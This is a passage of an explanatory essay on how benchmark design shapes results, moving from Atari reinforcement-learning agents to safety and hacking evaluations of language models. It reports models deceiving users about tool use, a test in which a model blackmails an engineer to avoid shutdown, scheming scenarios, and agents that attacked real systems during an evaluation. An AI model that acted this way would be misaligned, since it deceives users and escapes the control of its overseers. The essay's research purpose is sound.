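*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI in June 2026, describes a test that takes its openings from real conversations. The team used recent ChatGPT conversations with an older model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model wrote the next response, and graders checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The team used the share of responses with each kind of misbehaviour to forecast how often it would occur after release. After release, they applied the same graders to real traffic to check the forecasts.

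The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Williams and colleagues compared the method with OpenAI's existing test of difficult prompts, which uses conversations that had previously led models to misbehave. They looked at 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of forbidden content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The new method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in seven.

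The forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, in 11 of 20 categories the new method beat a simple guess that nothing would change, but on average it did no better than that guess. The worst miss was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

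To find out why, the team gave GPT-5.4 openings from its own deployment, which was exactly the right population. The largest errors mostly remained, so they came mainly from differences between the test environment and the real product, not from the choice of conversations. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

A realistic environment is hardest to provide for agents, whose tools act on files and networks outside the conversation. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools' replies in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's employees. At first, a judge model mistook the simulated version for the real one in 11.6% of pairs. This rose to 49.5% when the imitating model could consult the original session, a copy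 of the code from that date, past tool replies and read-only network services.

OpenAI later used such a simulation for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports that on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the model received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

These openings resemble human starts in that the system takes over from a position another player reached. A conversation held with the new model from the beginning might have gone differently. For chat, the experiment with GPT-5.4's own openings suggests that this matters fairly little. It could matter more for an agent that takes hundreds of steps, since each action changes what it meets next. The ChatGPT test also covers only the next response, so it cannot catch misbehaviour that develops over several turns.

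### Fresh samples and fixed sets

Human starts are a better model for safety evaluations than random delays. The nearest equivalent of a random delay would be a trivial edit to a prompt, such as a new name or date, and a model that has learned the expected answer would probably still give it. Openings from real use add situations that testers would not have thought of. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues exposed it when they applied their method to that release retrospectively, even though no one had written a test for it.

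A saved sample of real openings is still a fixed set, though, and a model can learn it just as an agent could learn 100 Atari positions. If a developer reuses the same conversations for every release and trains each model on the failures found in them, the results will improve whether or not the model behaves better elsewhere. Drawing new conversations for each release reduces this risk. The developer also has to keep the test conversations out of the training data, which takes some care because the ChatGPT conversations in the study came from users who had agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

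Outside researchers rarely have access to private conversations, so they have less choice. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. Any developer can also train on a public collection, which may make it less useful as a test.

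Sampling from ordinary use is a poor way to look for rare disasters. If a model does something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of including even one case. Sampling is also a poor way to measure hacking ability, because few users ask for help breaking into a network. For both purposes, testers still have to construct the starting situation, and readers can interpret the result only if testers publish what the model was given at the start.

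## Sticky actions and altered games

Random delays and human starts vary only how a game begins. Sticky actions, which Machado and colleagues proposed in 2017, add randomness throughout play by sometimes repeating the agent's previous action, so a fixed list of button presses soon stops matching what is happening in the game.

### How the rule works

Suppose the agent chooses action a, and the emulator executed action b on the previous frame. The emulator then executes

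a with probability 1 − s, or b with probability s

where s is usually 0.25. Machado and colleagues had three aims for this design. The executed action should depend only on the agent's choice and the action just before it, because the standard model of reinforcement learning assumes that the more distant past doesn't matter. The games should stay as hard as before for agents that do not exploit determinism. And the rule should need no changes to the emulator, only to the ALE code that passes actions to it.

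The typical delay is short. Suppose an agent in Breakout switches from left to right and then holds right. For the paddle to keep going left for exactly k extra frames, the emulator must repeat the old action k times and then stop repeating it. The probability of this is

sᵏ · (1 − s)

and the average delay is s/(1 − s) frames. With s = 0.25 that is a third of a frame, or 1/180 of a second. (Machado and colleagues print the formula with s and 1 − s exchanged, which would make the average delay three frames.)

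The emulator randomly determines whether to repeat the previous action on every frame, including those within a frame skip. With the usual skip of four, the new action starts on the first frame 75% of the time and by the second frame 94% of the time. It fails to start within the four frames only 0.4% of the time, so an agent that responds to the screen loses little control.

Sticky actions don't affect a program that holds down one button, but they can easily disrupt a memorised sequence, because each change of action has a 25% chance of coming late. A sequence with 20 changes runs exactly on time with probability 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. With 100 changes, the probability is about 3 in 10 trillion. Some delays do no harm, but a program that ignores the screen can't correct for the ones that do.

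### Tests on memorising agents

Hausknecht and Stone had tried a similar rule in 2015, along with two other kinds of noise, on 61 games. They used the two agents described earlier, one evolved on deterministic games and the other with occasional random actions. The ideal noise would lower the first agent's scores without changing the second's.

Starting each game with up to 499 "do nothing" actions changed the memorising agent's score in every game except Pitfall, where it scored zero either way. But it also hurt the noise-trained agent badly, and Hausknecht and Stone thought it might be too harsh. Replacing even 0.5% of the memorising agent's actions with random ones drastically reduced its scores. Repeating the last action hurt the memorising agent just as much but had very little effect on the noise-trained agent, so Hausknecht and Stone judged it the best of the three methods.

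They also noted that repetition can't affect a policy that only uses one action. Sticky actions therefore don't affect the agents that avoided losing points in Tennis by never playing.

Machado and colleagues then repeated their comparison of the Brute with two ordinary learning methods, adding sticky actions. The table shows average scores without and with sticky actions.

| Game | The Brute | Sarsa(λ) + Blob-PROST | DQN |
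|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |

The Brute lost at least 62% of its score in every game and went from first to last in Asterix and Space Invaders, even though it also trained with sticky actions. Once the same button presses can lead to different screens, its record of past games rarely matches the game it is playing.

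DQN's scores changed by 11% at most. Sarsa(λ) lost 18% in Asterix and 19% in Space Invaders, so sticky actions only approximately met the aim of leaving the difficulty unchanged. Either the noise makes these games somewhat harder for Sarsa(λ), or Sarsa(λ) had gained a little from their predictability.

### The ledge in Q\*bert

Other kinds of noise also stop memorised play, but they can lower the scores of agents that play properly. The clearest case is Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and loses a life by jumping off the edge.

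If the emulator replaces some of the agent's choices with random actions, a random action can throw a careful player off the pyramid. With sticky actions, the agent can protect itself by switching to "do nothing" while it is still in the air. If it switches five frames before landing, the chance that the old action is still running when it lands is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. The agent can't protect itself this way against a random delay, because the old action continues until the delay ends, whatever the agent has chosen since.

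OpenAI's Gym software used random frame skips, which make each action last for a random number of frames. The agent still chooses its actions but can't react to anything until the current one ends. Its actions also take effect immediately, so it has perfect reaction time. Another option is to keep the game running while the agent decides, so that natural delays add randomness. Machado and colleagues objected that results would differ between computers, and that a fast enough connection would make the game deterministic again.

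### Agents that pass the noise test and fail an easier game

An agent has to react to the screen to do well with sticky actions, but it may be reacting to the wrong thing. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) used HackAtari, a set of more than 224 variations on 33 Atari games, to find many such agents. The games' source code isn't public, so they made the variations by overwriting values in the console's memory while the game ran.

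Most of the variations make a game easier or change only its appearance. This matters because a lower score on a harder game might mean only that the game is harder. The agents trained on the original games for 200 million frames and were tested on the altered ones, with sticky actions in both cases. PPO and IMPALA in the table are two other widely used learning methods, and the figures are interquartile means.

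| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball coloured red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
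| Star Gunner: flying enemies stand still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

Pong scores run from −21 to 21, so DQN went from winning almost every point to losing most of them. In the ordinary game, the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down. Agents learn to judge the ball's height from that paddle, so they miss when it stops moving. Tools that highlight the parts of the screen an agent uses had not exposed this, because they marked the ball and both paddles, as expected for a good player.

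For comparison, Blüml and colleagues ran an online study with 128 people (the paper also gives the number as 134). Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. People did better on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its score in 10 of them.

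People look somewhat better in this comparison than they should, because they always played the altered version last and had more practice by then. Some changes also remove a source of points, such as the monkeys in Kangaroo, which the player can punch for a reward. Neither the lost points nor the extra practice explains why agents that had scored thousands of points in Kangaroo scored almost nothing when the path to the goal was clear.

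Many of the cartridges also contain altered versions of their games, with different modes and difficulty levels. Machado and colleagues added these to the ALE in the same release as sticky actions. There are 414 versions across 48 games, and like the original games, they are free of experimenter's bias.

Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, used these modes to test DQN agents that had trained on the standard version for 50 million frames. Because an altered version might be harder, which would also lower scores, they trained new DQN agents on each one for the same number of frames. In Space Invaders with moving shields, the transferred agents scored 259 and the new ones 754. In a version of Freeway that differs only in that cars change speed, the transferred agents scored 15.8 and the new ones 29.9. The new agents' scores show that DQN could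 learn these versions, so the gap measures how little of the transferred agents' skill carried over.

### Memorised levels

An agent can also memorise a whole level and still cope with noise. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents on small mazes with objects to collect or avoid. The best possible reward was 2.1 in every maze. Agents trained on 10 mazes and agents trained on 10,000 both reached it in training, but on new mazes the first group averaged −0.1 and the second 2.1.

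In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues assigned rewards at random in each maze, so an object worth collecting in one maze might be harmful in the next. Each maze kept the same rewards every time it appeared. Nothing an agent learned in one maze could help it in another. Agents trained on 1,000 such mazes still averaged 2.0 in training, but they averaged −0.1 on new mazes.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether noise would expose the memorisation by putting agents back in their training mazes with sticky actions, random starting positions, or both. Scores stayed high, and changing the stickiness made little difference. A late action usually moves the agent only slightly off its path, and a network that has learned the maze can continue from there. The researchers concluded that testers need separate training and test levels even when the environment is noisy.

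*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduces Procgen, a benchmark of 16 Atari-style games built on this principle. A program generates a practically unlimited number of levels for each game. Within a level, the same actions always have the same results, but a memorised sequence still fails because the agent meets levels it has never played.

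In one experiment, Cobbe and colleagues removed this variety. Agents always played the same levels in the same order, much as they do in the ALE, and in most games became competent at the first several. Testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general. Agents trained on varied levels needed as many as 10,000 of them to do as well on new levels as on the training levels. Cobbe and colleagues wrote that sticky actions "only superficially address" the problem.

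Testing on unseen levels won't expose an agent that relies on a misleading cue if every level the program generates contains that cue. In ordinary Pong, the opponent's paddle always follows the ball, so no number of ordinary games would have exposed the agents that watched the paddle. Testers had to change the game so that the paddle no longer followed the ball.

### Rewording a capability test

Testers of language models can reword a question or reorder its answer choices. Like sticky actions, these changes leave the task essentially the same and expose a system that depends on the task's exact form. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that reordering the answer choices lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, by up to 13%.

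*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes a similar test with 100 MMLU questions and six models. When the questions referred to their subject indirectly, accuracy fell by 7 percentage points on average and by almost 20 in law and ethics. Those two subjects also had high rates of contamination. But indirect questions may be harder in themselves, so recall may not explain the whole drop.

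Contamination may matter less for comparing models. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.997 between rankings based on original questions and rankings based on paraphrases. Only 3 of 188 combinations of model and benchmark showed well-supported signs that one model had gained more than the rest. But a dangerous-capability evaluation usually tests whether a model has passed a fixed threshold. If contamination raises every model's score, passing the threshold no longer shows that a model has the capability, even if the ranking stays the same. The problem may also be growing. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports that contamination had worsened sharply within a month and now affected base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants.

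The closest parallel to the Atari experiments is a study of hacking tests by Imperial College London and the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) took 16 public challenges in which a model must recover a secret, the flag, from a flawed program. They rewrote each program in 23 ways that did not change what it did, and confirmed automatically that the original solution still worked. They then ran nine models, some with more than one reasoning setting, five times on every version.

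| Change to the program | Success rate |
|---|---|
| New names, added comments | 96.1% |
| Added functions that are never used | 94.3% |
| Added loops that never run | 88.5% |
| Added comments, functions, loops and conditions | 64.0% |
| The same, with new names | 55.7% |
| Automatic obfuscation, with encrypted text and compressed code | 28.4% |

Changing familiar names and the look of the code had almost no effect, so the models did not depend on recognising them. The larger drops probably reflect harder tasks rather than failures of memory. Models made many more tool calls on the heavily altered programs, and some wrote scripts to try to undo the obfuscation. Each run was also limited to 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words), a limit Honarvar and colleagues had set with the original programs in mind.

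These tests could miss a model that had memorised a flag. The programs still did the same thing, so the flags presumably stayed the same, and the model could have submitted one however the code had been changed. Leading models could also already solve the 16 challenges reliably, so the study provides little evidence about recall on harder ones.

Rewording a test can change its result for reasons unrelated to memory. In *Beyond Refusal* (2026), models looked for security flaws in the same code under differently worded instructions. Adding security jargon or a different explanation of why the work was authorised changed which flaw a model reported and which lines it flagged. If a model does worse after such a change, the new wording may have triggered behaviour learned in safety training.

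Atari researchers could count any drop in score under added noise against the agent. Testers of dangerous capabilities can't treat every failure under a new wording that way, because an attacker can try several wordings and keep the one that works. Suppose a model succeeds with one fair wording and fails with four others. If the success recurs when the tester repeats it and didn't come from a memorised answer, it is a better guide to the danger than the average over all five, which would understate the risk. This is an inference from how attackers work, and no Atari result bears on it.

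### Rewording an alignment test

Small changes in wording also affect measured behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) examines models that had become broadly malicious after training on a narrow set of bad examples. The researchers added one or a few random tokens to the end of each of eight test questions. These meaningless additions caused large changes in how malicious the answers were, averaged over 30 responses. Two methods that used the model's internal activity could not reliably predict these changes.

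*A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) similarly concludes that a result from a single prompt format can mislead in tests of whether models give unsafe answers. The worst result deserves the most attention in an alignment evaluation because users will word their requests to a released model in all kinds of ways. A tester who reports the average should therefore also report the spread.

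A model might pass a test with any wording and still have learned too narrow a lesson, as the maze agents had. The best evidence of this comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). It used honeypots, which are tests that give a model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over three such tests.

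Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the assistant resisted the temptation. They later added explanations of the assistant's values to the responses. Finally, they tried a different kind of conversation, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice.

| Training data | Amount | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
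| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas; assistant behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas; assistant also explains its values | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

On these tests alone, the last two rows look equally good. Kutasov and colleagues also ran automated audits, which cover many other situations. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in these audits, while the model trained on advice did best. The researchers warn that training on cases like the test is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without greatly reducing it.

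Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows the same pattern. It had trained on such dilemmas and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment.

The maze agents had also scored equally in training and very differently elsewhere. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found something similar in language models. They trained models on documents about a model specification, a developer's statement of how its model should behave, and then gave the models standard alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents discussed. A test that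 closely resembled the alignment training might not distinguish these models.

### Keeping variants unseen

Held-out variants can become less useful with repeated use, just as a saved set of real conversations can. Blüml and colleagues warn that this could happen to HackAtari as it becomes popular. It could happen to Anthropic's audits even if no model trains on them, because a developer who tries ten sets of training data and keeps the one with the best audit score has begun to fit the training data to the audit.

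Procgen avoids this by generating new levels indefinitely, and safety testers can partly do the same. *SchemeArena* (2026) describes tests of whether an AI agent schemes, or secretly works against the people it serves. Each scenario combines separate factors that testers can change one at a time to find out which conditions make scheming more likely. A developer could train on some combinations of factors and keep others for testing.

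Scenarios from one generator may still share a cue, as all ordinary games of Pong do, so some of the held-out tests should come from people who built neither the generator nor the model.

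## Time limits, lives and permitted actions

An agent that has properly learned a game can still get very different scores under different evaluation rules. Atari researchers disagreed about how long an episode should last, whether losing a life should end it during training, and how many joystick actions the agent should choose from. Safety testers must similarly decide how long a model may work on a task and which tools it may use.

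### Ties at the time limit

The ALE's developers added a time limit for the few games that might otherwise never end, but researchers later applied one to every game. Machado and colleagues stopped episodes after 5 minutes, and most later studies stopped them after 30. In easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, a good agent never dies, so its score is roughly proportional to the time allowed, and it scores about six times as much in 30 minutes as in 5.

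A time limit also hides differences between strong agents. Toromanoff and colleagues found that three of the best agents at the time, Ape-X, Rainbow and IQN, had almost identical published scores in Atlantis and Video Pinball. All three had played until time ran out, so the small gaps between their scores came from minor variations, not from better algorithms. As agents improve, they reach the time limit in more games. Human players set their records over several hours, and no agent could have matched those scores in 30 minutes.

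Confusion over the limit also led to errors. The PPO paper reports 2,311,815 points in Atlantis, a score that Toromanoff and colleagues judged almost certainly wrong because it seems impossible to reach in 30 minutes. The researchers behind another agent, C51, made the same mistake and later published a correction.

Toromanoff and colleagues measured the effect of the time limit by training Rainbow under their SABER rules and recording its scores at 5 minutes, at 30 minutes and with no limit. In the table, 0% is random play and 100% is the human world record.

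| Time limit | Median | Mean | Games above the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 1 |
| None | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3 |

The median rises by a fifth, while the mean rises by two thirds because a few games continue for hours. Part of the mean's rise is artificial. An agent that never dies has no final score, so Toromanoff and colleagues counted a game as 200% of the record if the agent was still scoring after 100 hours. Each such game adds about 3.4 percentage points to a mean over 58 games.

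Removing the limit therefore distinguishes an agent that can play forever from one that can't, but not two agents that both can, since both get 200%. For example, Rainbow-IQN, Toromanoff and colleagues' improved version of Rainbow, played Asteroids indefinitely in all five of its training runs, while the original Rainbow never did.

### Five minutes without a reward

Toromanoff and colleagues couldn't let every game run without a time limit because of a bug in the emulator. BattleZone regularly reached a state in which nothing the agent did would earn a reward or end the game, even after 20 hours of random actions. Yars' Revenge sometimes did the same. One such episode could ruin a whole training run. The team found the bug by chance and thought other games probably had it too.

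SABER ends an episode after 5 minutes (18,000 frames) without a reward, or after 100 hours in total. The 5-minute limit stops a frozen game, or a game of Tennis in which the agent never serves, but lets an agent continue while it is still scoring. Any reward resets this limit, so an agent that collects the same small reward over and over can continue for the full 100 hours.

A similar rule would be harder to apply to a hacking test. The only reward on the practice network may be the protected file at the end, and a model can do a lot of useful work before it gets there. Testers could count intermediate steps as progress, such as gaining access to a new machine, but they would still risk stopping a model that was making progress toward the next one.

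### Lives and buttons

Most games that give the player several lives end only when all of them are gone. The DQN team tested its agent on whole games but ended each training episode as soon as the agent lost a life. DQN normally adjusts its estimate for an action towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next situation. When an episode ends, the target is only the reward. An agent whose training episodes end with each life therefore learns that a fatal move forfeits all later points. If episodes end only at game over, the target for a move that loses an earlier life still includes the points predicted for the next life. That prediction may be almost as high as it was before the agent died, which makes it harder for the agent to learn that dying matters.

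Machado and colleagues cite a later finding that ending episodes at each death can also lower an agent's scores, possibly because the agent treats losing one life as losing everything and becomes too cautious. They recommend using only the game-over signal to end episodes, because the benefit of ending them at each death is doubtful and a general agent should need as little game-specific information as possible.

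Many researchers also limited the agent to actions that have a distinct effect in the game. In Phoenix, for example, left, up-left and down-left all move the ship left, so the shorter list keeps only one of them. With this list, an agent that explores at random wastes fewer moves, but someone has solved a small part of the problem for it. The list differs between versions of the ALE for some games, which made one published Breakout result hard to reproduce.

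To test both choices, Castro trained DQN five times under each setting. Each choice could change the scores considerably, even though the algorithm stayed the same. Some popular software libraries end an episode by default when a life is lost and others don't, so researchers can differ on this without choosing to.

The two choices can also interact. In Breakout and many other games, the player has to press the fire button to start, and sometimes again after losing a life. Toromanoff and colleagues found that agents could get stuck for long periods because they hadn't pressed it, which filled their stored experience with useless moves. Learning to press the button is probably harder with 18 actions than with a short list, and it matters more when the episode continues after a lost life. The team kept the stricter rules anyway because they thought a general agent should be able to learn this.

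Together, these rules lowered Rainbow's score considerably. Its median was 4.20% of the world record in its original 30-minute test, and 2.61% when Toromanoff and colleagues retrained it with sticky actions, no life signal and all 18 actions. That drop of 1.59 points is almost as large as the 1.8 points separating Rainbow from DQN under equal rules. The experiment changed all three settings at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of each. Sticky actions alone had changed DQN's scores by at most 11% in five games, which suggests that the other two settings caused much of the drop, although Rainbow may respond differently.

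### Thirty seconds for vision-language models

*AtariBench* runs each game for a fixed 30 seconds. If a model loses all its lives before time runs out, the game restarts at once. *AtariBench* originally ended each run at game over, but the researchers found that the score then depended partly on how cautious the model was, which a sentence in the prompt could change.

To demonstrate the problem in Phoenix, they told two models that avoiding bombs was the top priority, then classified 100 samples of each model's written reasoning as focused on survival, focused on points, or neutral.

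| Model | Survival-focused samples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 → 25 | 177.9 → 195.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 → 16 | 239.5 → 243.8 |

This is weak evidence, because Gemini 2.5 Pro became less focused on survival after being told to survive, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain of 17.5 points could easily be due to chance. In 30 other Flash runs that also ended at game over, the average had a standard error of 19.5 points.

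The better argument for a fixed window is that it makes scores less erratic. In Demon Attack, the standard deviation of Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores was 52% of its average when runs ended at game over and 33% with the fixed window. In Phoenix it fell from 62% to 44%. The drawback is that a model loses very little by dying, because it gets a new game immediately. A reckless player may therefore do as well as a careful one, and a 30-second window doesn't test the later stages of a game. Even in that window, agents trained with reinforcement learning on a single game came first in 14 of the 16 games for which the researchers had such an agent, ahead of models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

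*AtariBench* also sends models a text message when they lose a life or score points. Without these messages, Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes failed to serve a new ball in Breakout, and its average fell from 2.3 to 1.5. The stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally well with and without them. This kind of help can therefore narrow the gap between weak and strong models.

Removing the effect of caution makes sense in a test of skill, but in an alignment evaluation the tester may want to know how much risk a model takes and how easily a prompt changes that.

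### Larger budgets in hacking tests

Testers usually limit how many tokens a language model may use in a run, though some limit turns, time or cost. Until late 2025, a higher limit rarely changed the result of a hacking test, because most models soon got stuck. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular then found that newer models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes tests with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

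The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled:

success rate ≈ a + b · log₂(tokens)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the model and the tasks. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. A tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would have measured 17.5%. The formula can hold only over a limited range, since no success rate exceeds 100%.

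An attacker can afford these budgets. At the 50-million limit, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Testing costs much more because it takes many tasks and several attempts at each.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* later reported the same pattern outside hacking. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on software engineering tasks. In both software and hacking, models need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a company network, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

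The token budget affects estimates of how capable the best models are and how fast they are improving. AISI measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, the estimated horizon on hacking tasks rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens, so the trend for models from the past year is about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI estimates that the horizon has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that is the rate at the smaller budget, a trend 60% steeper would double the horizon every 2.9 months.

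More tokens don't help on every task. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying out an attack. Earlier results from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, also suggested that the gains might not extend to all software tasks.

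### Why a curve is better than one score

A model's result at a fixed budget is a lower bound on what it can do on the same test with a larger budget. A model that can finish a task with 10 million tokens can also finish it with 50 million, because it can stop early. A model that fails with 10 million might succeed with more. However, the result may overstate what the model could do to a real target if the model copied a leaked answer or the practice network had no defenders.

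Plotting success against budget helps a reader judge how much the limit may have lowered the score. If the curve is still rising at the last budget tested, the model would probably have done better with more. Testers often raise the budget until the score stops rising and report that score, but METR (2026) points out that this score is undefined if the curve never flattens. Testers can instead fix a target score and report the smallest budget that reaches it, but this gives a number only if the model can reach the target.

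*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that an apparent plateau in scores may come from a limit on turns or time. If a test allows 10 million tokens but stops every run after 50 turns, raising the token budget to 100 million may change nothing. Testers therefore need to report every limit and check which one stopped the runs.

The number of attempts also matters. If a model succeeds in 5% of independent attempts, it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20. But several short attempts can't always replace a long one. Twelve attempts at The Last Ones with 2.5 million tokens each would use 30 million tokens in total, and by AISI's results all of them would fail.

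Irregular also suggests measuring the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each attempt costs $10 and 30% succeed, the cost per success is about $33. It is high when the budget is too small for many successes, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already failed. AISI suggests choosing a budget near the point where the cost per success is lowest. That budget is a good estimate of what an economical attacker would spend, but a determined attacker might pay much more for one success on a hard target.

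A low limit can still be useful for comparing models. In May 2026, AISI explained that it kept a limit of 2.5 million tokens for its time-horizon estimates, even though this understated what models could do, because without it models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. Comparisons fail when too many systems reach the highest possible result. AISI's token limit prevents this, whereas the time limit in Atlantis caused it by making strong agents tie.

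This has since happened on AISI's hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, which has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The success rate therefore shows that both are highly capable, but testers can't use it to tell which is better. To compare the two, they would need a harder network or another measure, such as the number of tokens used.

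### How much help to allow

Removing the life signal and the short action lists made Atari comparisons fairer, because some agents no longer got help that others lacked. But an attacker can give a model the best tools available, restart it when it fails and pay for more tokens, so a dangerous-capability evaluation should allow the same help.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* recommends matching a test's compute budget to the likely resources of the attacker the tester has in mind. A criminal with a few hundred dollars could afford a few dozen of AISI's 50-million-token runs, and a government could afford thousands. As tokens get cheaper, others will be able to afford budgets that only a government can afford today, so testers need results for larger budgets than today's typical attacker would use.

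Some obstacles have little to do with the ability being tested, such as a refusal, a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs) or a lost server connection. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues for letting a person help at such points when the aim is to find the upper limit of what a model can do. A real attacker could do the same. But testers should record each intervention, because a person who also corrects the model's plan is supplying part of the skill. AISI avoided refusals in the Zero Energy test by running the models without their cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, but not what an ordinary user could get the released versions to do.

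Internet access is the hardest kind of help to grant safely. AISI gave it to agents in a hacking evaluation because an attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents used it against real systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its control of internet access and began monitoring runs live. AISI resumed most of its testing around the start of October. Testers who block the internet for safety should report this alongside the token budget, because their results may understate what an attacker could achieve.

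AISI had designed the test to measure ability, but the incident also gave evidence about how the agents behave. In an alignment evaluation, the time and tools a model is given determine how many opportunities it has to overstep its instructions. If a model does so once in every 1,000 steps on average, a 50-step test has about a 5% chance of catching it, while a 2,000-step test has about an 86% chance. A model with no internet access can't misuse it. Good behaviour in a short test without internet access is therefore weak evidence about how a model will behave in a long task with real tools.

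## Scores that rewarded the wrong thing, and graders that can be fooled

Even if an agent starts fairly, plays with sticky actions and has all the time it needs, its result will mislead if the score is wrong. Atari scores went wrong in three ways: a game had a bug that gave the agent points, the rewards used in training led the agent away from good play, or the software misread the score. Testers of language models face the same problems, and a model that can write and run code can often also change the program that grades it, which an Atari agent could hardly do.

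### A bug in Q\*bert worth nearly a million points

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained agents with evolution strategies, a method from the 1970s that uses only the final score of each episode. In each round, the program makes 798 randomly altered copies of a neural network and plays one episode with each. It then moves the network's parameters θ in the direction of the changes that worked best:

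new θ = θ + σ · (w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀)

Here ε₁ to ε₅₀ are the random changes in the 50 highest-scoring copies, and σ sets the size of the changes. The weights w add up to 1 and are largest for the best copies.

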